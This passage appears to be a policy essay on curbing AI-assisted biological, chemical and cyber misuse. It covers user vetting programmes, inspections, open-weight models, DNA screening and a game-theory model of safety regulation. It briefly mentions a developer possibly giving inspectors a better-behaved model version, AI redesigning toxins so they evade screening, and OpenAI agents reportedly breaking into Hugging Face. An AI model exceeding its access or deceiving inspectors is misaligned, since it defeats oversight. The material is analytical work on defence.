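While lawmakers debate thresholds, leading developers have begun to license their own users. Their newest models refuse to give most people detailed help with advanced biology or hacking, but the companies relax these refusals for customers who prove their identity and show why they need the help. Each company screens customers under private contracts, so it writes the rules, checks the applicants and reviews its own mistakes.

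### Vetting biologists and security testers

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its tests indicated that the model could significantly help a malicious user with biology. The company therefore launched it with almost all biology questions blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Smaller AI systems called classifiers detect requests involving sensitive biology and pass them to a model that is weaker in the subject. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that researchers objected at once.

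In August Anthropic retrained the classifiers, which reduced these switches by about 85% in its tests. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most. The classifiers still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, because honest and malicious requests in these fields can look the same. For example, a vaccine developer may have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine targets, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

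Vetting users gives the developer some of the context that a request lacks. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers approved professionals more permissive biology safeguards, and its *Cyber Verification Program* sorts security professionals into three tiers. OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* contains the terms for its general models, and *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes access to a specialised model family.

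| Programme | Who can apply | What the developer asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Proof of identity or business registration, a description of the work, basic account security |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also evidence of professional testing work, staff background checks and stronger security |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users | Also proof of authority to test such systems; the US government takes part in the review |
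| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | From individuals, proof of identity, a paid plan and a physical security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| OpenAI: biology access to general models | Organisations | A research purpose that fits the institution's mission, and controls on its own staff |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Organisations, and laboratories at US universities | Verification of the organisation and details of the intended research |

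Approved users still face limits. In all three of its security tiers, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, attacks that shut down online services, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Anthropic (2026) also told an approved user by email that ransomware development would stay blocked whatever the user's status. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users to test systems without the owner's permission or pass their access on to customers, although it has a separate programme for partners who build products.

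The companies also monitor approved users. Anthropic requires them to let it retain their data, with exceptions for some organisations. OpenAI monitors users of Rosalind Discovery, its tier for everyday science, more strictly than users of Rosalind Research, which supports more advanced work and requires a further review. Customers with access to the general models for biology must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours, the same deadline EU law sets for shops to report suspicious chemical sales.

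Monitoring has already led to refusals. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* summarises a New York Times report that Anthropic cut off several users in 2026 after their activity came close to weapons research. Anthropic didn't know whether they meant harm, so it may have stopped an attack or ended a legitimate project.

Vetting should still work better than judging every user by their questions, because it shrinks the group that needs close attention and makes attackers identify themselves. But identity checks don't show what someone intends. Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and its own companies, so it might have passed a simple check of business registration. Red Team Access would have been harder to get, because a small testing firm needs at least two testers with professional certificates and evidence of recent work for clients.

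### Wrongful refusals and appeals

When a developer wrongly denies a scientist access to a model, the scientist loses time or a project, and patients may wait longer for a treatment. The developer loses little, because the scientist can keep paying for a weaker model. In 2026, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, but kept biologists and chemists on its older Opus class of models while it built an access programme with the US government.

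Like a chemical shop that fears liability, a company in this position has reason to block more than necessary. OpenAI's biology terms further reduce its exposure by making customers pay if a third party wins damages for a use that broke the terms. A small laboratory may be able to cover an ordinary lawsuit this way, but not the damages from a catastrophe.

Some applicants are also more likely to be refused than others. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its academic route to GPT-Rosalind is open only to American universities. A large company can assign someone to collect certificates and security records, whereas an independent researcher has to do it alone.

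Applicants who think a decision is wrong can usually appeal only to the company that made it. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, and approved users can send it a form if they think a classifier has blocked legitimate work. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. At OpenAI, support staff can't override a failed Daybreak verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once removed some individual users' access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee that they would get their access back.

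A government agency that refuses a licence usually has to give reasons and defend them before a court or tribunal if the applicant challenges the refusal. Lawmakers could require something similar of developers that refuse access to a model, such as a deadline for the decision, a written explanation and an appeal to an independent reviewer. Attackers would learn how to pass the checks from full explanations, but the reviewer could see confidential evidence that the applicant can't. Developers would probably still make the first decision, since they can see suspicious activity and suspend an account within minutes.

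A law could also deal with attackers who try one developer after another. Members of the Australia Group tell one another when they refuse a chemical export, and developers could do the same when they refuse an applicant. Innocent applicants would then need a right to appeal even more, because one company's mistake could lead all the others to refuse them too.

### What could an inspector check?

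Vetting customers achieves little if the developer has underestimated its model or let someone steal the weights. An inspector could start by comparing what the developer's chips could have done with its workload records. Suppose a data centre has 50,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they would take about 58 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws. If the records account for only 40 of the past 60 days, the chips could have done about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in the other 20, well above the EU's threshold. The inspector would then ask what the chips were doing on those days, as a chemical inspector would ask where a missing tonne of precursor had gone.

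*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive regular, anonymised usage reports. They could also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too late may be busy with an undeclared training run. If 5% of the chips were working on such a run, a test of 100 chips would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor would learn only whether a chip was in use, so the company's data would stay private.

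These methods get weaker as training needs less compute. Belfield assumes that progress will keep requiring more compute, and accepts that the proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms changed that. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train suggests that this is already happening. A smaller training run is easier to hide among a data centre's ordinary work, and chip records can't show how dangerous the resulting model is.

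An inspector therefore also needs to test the model. A developer could hand over a weaker or better-behaved version than the one it uses, so the inspector should check that the two files match by comparing their hashes, which are short codes computed from each file that almost certainly differ if even one weight differs. Inspectors would also want to test the model without its classifiers and refusals, because a thief who stole the weights could run it that way.

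Inspectors could judge how likely the weights are to be stolen by examining who can reach them and hiring specialists to try to break in. Belfield cites a RAND scale of five security levels. A company at the third level could probably stop organised criminals and its own disloyal staff, but no AI company had reached that level in 2024. Companies have since tightened security, but a government can't tell by how much from their announcements alone.

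By reading incident logs, inspectors would learn of near misses that a company doesn't have to report. For example, OpenAI didn't have to tell California when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but an inspector with access to the company's logs could have read about it. All these checks should cover models that the company uses only internally. A developer may have its most capable model for months before the public does, and a thief or a disloyal employee could misuse it during that time.

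### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic began a voluntary form of inspection in autumn 2026. In September its chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies host **embedded evaluators**, outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators can watch models during training, follow release decisions and question staff directly. They can also report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

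Six employees of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, had started work in Anthropic's offices by mid-October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. SecureBio's work is probably the most relevant to catastrophic misuse, since METR's first published assessments are about how much AI is speeding up AI research.

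Those assessments are still a useful test of whether an evaluator can disagree with its host. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic let them publish this, which suggests it wanted more than praise.

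Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's assessment of Anthropic. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this material could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to reveal whether they depended on the removed evidence, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

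The OPCW's inspection reports are confidential too, but its inspectors answer to governments. Anthropic chose its own evaluators and pays some of them. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that when Anthropic announced its payments to Accenture, it said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has reason to stay on good terms with AI developers.

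The two companies each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. For Anthropic, that would come to $200 million a year, enough to repeat the Active Site laboratory trial about 105 times. But money can't settle what evaluators may see or how they should report it, and Anthropic concedes that no standards exist for either. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

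Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A company can end a voluntary arrangement when the findings would cost the company money, which is when the arrangement matters most. Anthropic and other companies have promised in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but they could drop that promise more easily than a legal duty. Illinois law will require yearly audits. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Such a law could give evaluators a right of access that companies couldn't withdraw, and fund them through a fee on all large developers.

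### Inspection across borders

National inspectors can't visit a data centre in another country without its government's consent. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would check whether each country regulates frontier AI properly, and later pilot inspections of data centres. A separate agreement would bar countries without certified regulation from importing the most advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would make random checks that chips were where their owners claimed.

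Governments would have a strong incentive to join, because few countries can make such chips. Many steps in producing them have only one to three suppliers worldwide, according to Belfield, while the nuclear goods that exporting countries control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* goes further and suggests chips that themselves enforce a limit on training compute, though it acknowledges that some of this hardware isn't ready to use.

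*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares several earlier treaties, which suggest what inspection can and can't do. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union breached it with a secret weapons programme that defectors eventually exposed. The United States rejected a proposed verification system, partly to protect companies' secrets. AI developers would probably raise the same objection.

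Inspectors may miss a secret programme even when they have legal powers. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work. Inspectors then found violations. A government could also train a model in secret, so protection for whistleblowers matters as well as access to data centres.

The closest precedent for embedded evaluators is START I, an arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. It let each side station inspectors around the clock at certain sites to examine any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. The later New START treaty relied on periodic visits instead, possibly because a permanent presence was expensive and the two countries trusted each other more. Russia stopped allowing even those visits in 2022. An AI treaty would be just as vulnerable to a government that changed its mind, although chip suppliers could respond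 by cutting off new deliveries.

These proposals mainly concern governments and large developers. They could reveal an undeclared training run or poor security, but they wouldn't stop a small group from misusing a model that a developer had trained legally and published.

### Models that anyone can download

Vetting and monitoring stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can run a copy without an account. Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's biology safeguards two months after launch and could tighten them again at any time, but a developer can't correct mistakes in copies of a published model that people already have. Withdrawing the original download doesn't stop the model from spreading, because anyone with a copy can share it.

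How much this matters depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about a year. In October 2025 it put the average gap since 2023 at about three months, using a broader measure of ability. The two estimates use different methods, so the gap may not have shrunk that much. Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of open models if developers train them with the tests in mind.

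If open models lag restricted ones by three months, limiting a dangerous ability to vetted users keeps it from other people for about that long. Even a short delay can help, because DNA companies could improve their screening and police might find a plot already under way. But if a developer spends a year building a vetting programme for one model, an open model may offer similar help before the programme is ready.

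Leaving hazardous material out of the training data is one possible safeguard that survives publication of a model's weights, because the model never learns the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text. They then tried to teach the models the missing biology with up to 300 million tokens of further training. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with safeguards added after training, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

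That is a good result for an open-weight safeguard, but it has limits. The models could still use hazardous information if a user or a search tool supplied it in the request. The researchers' budget for further training was also small compared with what a well-funded group could afford, and a much larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the remaining data. Filtering also makes a model less useful to honest biologists who need that knowledge, and the developer can't make exceptions for them.

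Supporters of open models have good arguments. Outside researchers can study the weights directly instead of relying on a company's account, and a hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' data elsewhere. Open models also limit a few companies' power to decide who may use AI. A biologist whom OpenAI or Anthropic has wrongly refused can use an open model instead, and nobody can withdraw it later. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

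That conclusion is reasonable for most models, but not for the few that might give an attacker substantial help. Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually decide whether to authorise high-risk models based on independent tests, and require more tests or safeguards if the results were poor. Testers of an open-weight model should assume that someone will remove its refusals.

A developer could also release a model in stages, running it on its own servers for several months before publishing the weights. Monitoring during that time might reveal dangerous uses that the tests had missed. The delay would deprive honest users of some benefits of openness, but far fewer than a permanent ban would. Staged release would work only in countries that required it, though, because a model published anywhere else is available worldwide within hours.

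## Can the steps after the model be controlled instead?

After a developer publishes a dangerous model, governments can still regulate what an attacker does next. The attacker still has to obtain DNA or chemicals, so some people conclude that guarding these materials is enough and that governments can leave the models alone. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* describes the Chemical Weapons Convention as built on a similar premise, that controlling toxins, factories and precursors is enough to prevent misuse.

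The argument works only if the attacker needs something that is hard to get elsewhere and its supplier can recognise a dangerous order. Whether both are true depends on the kind of attack.

### How companies screen DNA orders

DNA stores genetic instructions as a sequence of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as letters. A biologist who needs a particular sequence can send the letters to a company and get the DNA by post. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that researchers still regard this step as the main chokepoint in biology, because it turns a sequence on a computer into physical material. In 2006, an American advisory board recommended concentrating on this step. That same year, a commercial supplier sold a piece of smallpox DNA without adequately vetting the buyer.

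Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene from a dangerous bacterium to develop a vaccine. The supplier's software compares the order with a database of **sequences of concern**, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and flags it. The supplier also checks the customer. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, Britain's guidance tells suppliers to verify the customer's identity for every order and to ask customers to update their details every 18 months. Customers should say in advance if an order contains a sequence of concern and explain why they need it. For some organisms, they must also prove that they can legally have the sequence.

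An employee then reviews the flagged order. The gene may be harmless by itself, or the laboratory may have a long record of vaccine research. If the customer's explanation doesn't fit the order, the company can refuse the sale and tell the authorities.

A DNA company can screen an order much more easily than an AI developer can judge a question about biology. The company sees the sequence being ordered, knows the delivery address and can take a few days to decide. Few honest customers order sequences of concern, so reviewers can look closely at those orders.

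### Who has to screen

Screening was voluntary at first, and governments mostly issued guidance. Companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agreed on common procedures, partly to stop buyers from looking for a supplier that didn't screen.

The United States went further on 5 November 2026 with a national policy on DNA and RNA orders. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy only from approved suppliers, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Until now, suppliers vouched for their own screening systems, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test them. A buyer who breaks the rules can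 lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This is stricter than any control on chemical equipment because it applies to every use, not only to the purchase.

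California's law covers more buyers. Governor Newsom signed AB 1864 on 30 September, and it applies to everyone who makes or sells the covered DNA or machines in the state, whoever pays for the research. Sellers must publicly attest that they comply, and a violation can cost up to $5,000 a day, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026). However, the law requires sellers to follow the federal framework as it stood in September 2024, which the White House replaced five weeks after Newsom signed the law. Tying the law to the 2024 version protects California if a future president weakens the federal rules, but it also means sellers may have to follow two sets of rules, and only the state legislature can update the older one.

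| Place | Position in early December 2026 | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Binding policy, in full force from October 2027 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and their suppliers |
| California | Law signed in September 2026 | All makers and sellers of covered DNA and machines in the state |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU |
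| Britain | Voluntary guidance since 2024 | All suppliers and users |
| New Zealand | Stalled bill | All suppliers |
| China | No national rule, though some large companies screen voluntarily | Nobody |

Of these places, only California has so far enacted a law that requires every seller to screen orders. The EU's proposal would also require screening, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue, but health ministers first debated it only in June, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. British ministers were considering a law in August, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). France has added synthetic DNA to its list of regulated biological materials, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that France hasn't told suppliers how to screen orders.

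American rules may have some effect abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign companies that want to sell to them have a reason to screen. The effect will be weaker if these companies screen only their American orders.

### What DNA screening misses

The biggest gap in the American policy is that it doesn't cover privately funded customers. An attacker is unlikely to have a federal research grant, so the policy would stop one only if suppliers screened all their customers. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may do so for convenience, but NTI notes that nothing requires it, and suppliers with only privately funded customers have little reason to pay for screening. The gap also affects legitimate research, since an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according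 to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to private customers. In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies' support is more telling than the AI companies', because the DNA companies would have to follow the rule and pay for the screening. But those that already screen would gain if the law made their cheaper competitors do the same, and AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that a universal rule would also lower costs through economies of scale.

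Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026, *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*). The share of orders screened is probably higher than this 10%, because the largest suppliers are more likely to screen. Some suppliers outside the 69 may also screen orders without advertising it.

Suppliers can also screen carelessly. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation ordered material from a dangerous virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped it, including 12 of the 13 in the industry consortium. The consortium members' failures are the most worrying evidence about DNA screening, because these companies had promised to be careful. A proper check on the customer might have stopped many of these orders regardless of the software's result, because the organisation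 had no laboratory.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes two targets for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, 28% of all suppliers would still let it through. The paper therefore also proposes keeping attackers uncertain about which suppliers are lax, so that each attempt risks a report to the police. Public lists of approved suppliers help honest buyers, but they also make it easier for attackers to work out which suppliers are lax.

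Several biosecurity experts have welcomed the American policy while doubting that it goes far enough. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarises their comments to the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was uncertain whether NIST would get the money for it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to create a huge amount of extra work for universities' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins observed that the policy covers only newly sold synthesisers and that ordering DNA isn't the only way to obtain a dangerous pathogen. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

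### Can AI disguise a dangerous protein?

Screening software recognises a dangerous sequence by its resemblance to known ones. If AI can design a protein that works like a known toxin but has a dissimilar sequence, the software may miss it. Microsoft researchers and their partners tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), published in Science. They used AI tools to redesign toxic proteins on a computer and checked whether the software DNA companies use would flag the results.

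Thousands of redesigned versions passed undetected before the researchers worked with the software's makers to fix it. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the sequences judged most dangerous, according to GlobalSpec. The redesigned proteins were computer predictions, and nobody knows how many would be toxic in real life, so the missed 3% could include many working toxins or none.

The study supports later controls in one respect, because the software's makers could fix the serious weakness the researchers found without changing any AI model or waiting for a new law. An updated screening system also works against designs from open-weight tools. But developers can release new AI tools before screening companies catch up. This resembles the contest over designer precursors, except that updating software takes much less time than listing a new precursor. Zakaria and colleagues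 report that performance varied by product in later tests of updated software.

Developers of design tools could make screening easier by marking what their tools produce. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Google DeepMind has built a prototype, SynthID Bio, that puts a hidden mark in the proteins its AI designs without impairing their function. A DNA company could then recognize orders that came from such a tool and check them more closely. This would help only with tools that add the mark, so a missing mark wouldn't be evidence that a design was safe.

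### Chemicals and remote laboratories

AI hasn't made it easier to buy a listed precursor from a careful seller, but it could weaken chemical controls by helping people find toxic chemicals or precursors that aren't on a list. Modern Diplomacy recounts an early warning from Urbina and colleagues in 2022, when a drug-discovery system generated more than 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, including new ones. These were only designs, and making one would still require materials, equipment and skill. The general purpose criterion would cover a weapon made from any of them, but inspectors who rely on lists might not recognise it.

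In its March 2026 report, the working group that advises the OPCW on AI was more concerned about AI combined with automated laboratories. In a **cloud laboratory**, customers send instructions over the internet and machines carry out the experiments. In a **self-driving laboratory**, AI also chooses which experiment to do next. Most of these facilities are still in advanced research centres, but the working group expects them to spread as commercial services and modular equipment make them easier to use.

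The group warned that such laboratories could change the traditional signs of chemical weapons work, because users would need less hands-on skill and might never visit the site. Purchase records would then show only part of the activity. If a laboratory buys chemicals in bulk for hundreds of customers, the seller sees an established business with a plausible need, and only the laboratory knows who requested which experiment.

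The operator of a remote laboratory is a possible control point. It knows the customer and the whole experiment, whereas a chemical shop sees only one purchase. There are also far fewer remote laboratories than shops. But a laboratory that works in grams could fall below most of the Chemical Weapons Convention's declaration thresholds, so national law would have to require operators to check their customers and review their requests, as DNA synthesis companies do.

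The working group didn't propose such a duty. It recommended that the OPCW formally monitor automated laboratories and learn to assess the risks. It also wants the organisation to keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to those open to the public without verification. OPCW staff would tell these companies about the risks and encourage them to manage access. These are sensible first steps, but a company could ignore the advice without breaking any rule.

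Another recommendation is that the OPCW share with national authorities a list of signs that someone is misusing AI. Examples include acquiring toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason and unusual patterns of questions on synthesis-planning platforms. Chemical sellers already look for the first sign. Only the platform's operator can see the second, so authorities would need the operator's cooperation. If a chemist ran the software on a private computer, no one else would have a record of its use.

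The working group also sees ways AI could strengthen the existing controls. It recommends a system to digitise states' declarations and help staff find inconsistencies, with human experts checking the results. This could help staff sort through the many mismatches between exporters' and importers' figures. The OPCW could also use AI to study chemicals related to known weapons before anyone misuses them. It would have to guard the results, since they would also be useful to an attacker.

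### Repairing software

A cyberattacker needs a computer, an internet connection and a way into the target. Millions of people buy computers and internet connections every week, so screening customers would be pointless. The way in is often a flaw in software the victim already owns, so the main control after the model is to find and repair flaws before attackers use them.

Fixing software flaws has some advantages over screening purchases. Nobody has to distinguish attackers from honest customers, and a good fix works against every attacker. Programmers also have to fix a given flaw only once, while a DNA company has to check every new order. But a fix protects people only after they install it. If a program has a million users and 95% install the fix within a month, 50,000 are still exposed after that month.

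AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets partner organisations search for them with a model called Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has also used to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 2026, reviewers had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws but maintainers had patched only 97, according to The Next Web. Anthropic acknowledged that finding flaws had become relatively easy compared with fixing them.

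The backlog had grown by November. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI has found, and the security firm VulnCheck reviewed it after five months. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix, and at that pace, about 43 fixes a month, clearing the rest would take more than nine years.

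These figures are rough at best. VulnCheck found many discrepancies in the published data, which covered only a small fraction of Anthropic's findings, and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger still lists as open. Repairs could also speed up, because AI can help write them. VulnCheck criticizes the claims made about the project, but it considers AI tools very valuable for finding flaws.

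Large companies seem to be coping better than open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. A recent release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle now issues fixes monthly instead of quarterly. Funding maintainers might therefore prevent more attacks than another rule for AI developers would, at least among attacks that exploit already reported flaws.

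Defenders can also catch an attack in progress. At one of Anthropic's partner banks, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal had broken into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. The criminal had got past the earlier defences, but the bank could still refuse to send the money. Defenders may have no similar chance to stop an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers before it does harm.

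### How much can later controls do?

Controls after the model could do the most in biology. A DNA company handles the dangerous item itself, few legitimate customers order it, and screening works regardless of which AI model the customer used. Most of the obstacles are matters of law and enforcement, which governments can address. But a successful biological attack could also do the most damage, so even a low failure rate may be too high. If screening stops 90% of attempts and a model's safeguards have already stopped half, 5% get through instead of 10%. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because people who can get past one control are often better than average at getting past another.

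In chemistry, later controls work well for a precursor that few people have an honest reason to buy, but poorly for chlorine or against a group that owns a plausible chemical business. Model safeguards add the most protection when an attacker can already get ordinary chemicals and lacks only the knowledge to misuse them.

Cybersecurity has the weakest later controls, because there is no sale to refuse and repairs are slow. Restricting a model that is very good at hacking can be worthwhile even if the restriction lasts only a few months, provided defenders get access first. If an open-weight model catches up in three months, the average gap Epoch AI estimated, maintainers working at the pace recorded in the ledger would have fixed only about 130 more flaws by then.

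## What happens when duties are split between model makers and downstream firms?

No single control stops every attack, so a government may want to place duties on several companies in the AI supply chain. But companies react to one another's duties. If the law makes a medical software firm responsible for the safety of its product, the developer of the underlying model may decide it can do less safety work.

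### A game between two firms

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this problem with a mathematical game. One firm makes a general-purpose AI model, and another adapts it for a particular market. The game has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the model, the final product, both or neither.
2. The model maker chooses how much to invest in safety and performance.
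3. The downstream firm sees the result and chooses how much to add.
4. The firms sell the product and split the revenue in a fixed proportion.

Both firms care only about profit, and the model maker can predict how the downstream firm will respond. Either can drop out, and then both earn nothing.

The simplest version leaves out performance. Let m be the safety that the model maker contributes and a the amount that the downstream firm adds. Suppose that revenue equals the product's total safety, the firms split it equally, and each contribution costs its own square. Their profits are then

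model maker: ½(m + a) − m²

downstream firm: ½(m + a) − a²

With no rule, each firm does best by contributing 0.25. The product's safety is 0.50 and each firm earns about 0.19.

Now suppose the law requires the final product to reach a safety level of 0.40. This rule reduces safety from 0.50 to 0.40, because the model maker can now contribute nothing and leave the downstream firm to supply the whole 0.40 if it wants to sell anything. The downstream firm earns only 0.04, which is still better than dropping out, and the model maker earns 0.20, slightly more than before. Without the rule, the model maker would contribute, because otherwise the downstream firm would add only 0.25 and there would be too little revenue to share.

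| Minimum safety required | Model maker adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Product 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Product 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Model 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Model 0.50 and product 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

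In this example, a minimum for the product alone reduces safety if it is set between 0.375 and 0.50, has no effect below that range, and improves safety above it. A strict rule for the product alone can therefore work, but it leaves the downstream firm with no profit, and a real firm would probably leave the market.

Setting a minimum safety standard for both the model and the product doubles safety and leaves both firms richer than having no rule. Without a rule, each firm invests too little in safety because it gets only half of the revenue that its safety work brings in. Both would gain if both invested more, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so unless the law makes it binding.

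The problem remains when the game also includes performance. Laufer and colleagues prove that if both firms would have invested in both safety and performance without a rule, and costs follow the same kind of formula, some weak rule for the downstream firm backfires. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms could renegotiate their shares after learning the rule. Some rules backfired under all three bargaining methods they tried.

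### Does the result apply to deliberate misuse?

The result depends on customers paying for safety. If neither firm would invest in safety without a rule, a rule can't make them invest less. Some industries have been close to that position. Arbel (*Catalytic Regulation*, 2026) notes that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge from its safety campaign.

The game also treats safety as a single quantity that either firm can supply. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer acknowledges that a medical software company can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the base model. That difficulty makes it more harmful for the model maker to cut back on safety, but also less tempting, because the downstream firm might then be unable to meet the standard, leaving no product to sell.

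Most of the analysis covers one model maker and one downstream firm. A large developer has thousands of business customers, so a weak rule for hospital software alone would give it little reason to change a model that it also sells to banks. A weak rule for every downstream product would be more likely to lead it to change the model. Laufer says the game doesn't measure the effect of any existing law, so it is better evidence that backfiring is possible than that it is common.

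The assumption about customers is especially doubtful for catastrophic misuse. A hospital will pay for accurate medical answers, but it gains little if the model also refuses to help a terrorist. Developers have other reasons to add such safeguards, including their reputation and concern for the public, but they might relax them if they expected someone else to do the work. For example, a developer might plausibly loosen its biology safeguards once DNA companies had to screen every order, but the game doesn't prove this, because the developer and the DNA companies don't share revenue.

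The risk of misuse also makes backfiring more dangerous, because attackers look for the least safe product. Under the 0.40 rule, a downstream firm that ignored the law would add 0.25 to a model with no safety, making its product half as safe as it would be with no rule. An attacker who used the model directly would face no safeguards, instead of the 0.25 that the model maker would otherwise have supplied. A rule that moves safety work downstream therefore depends on downstream users to do that work, including those who intend misuse.

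### Firms that modify models

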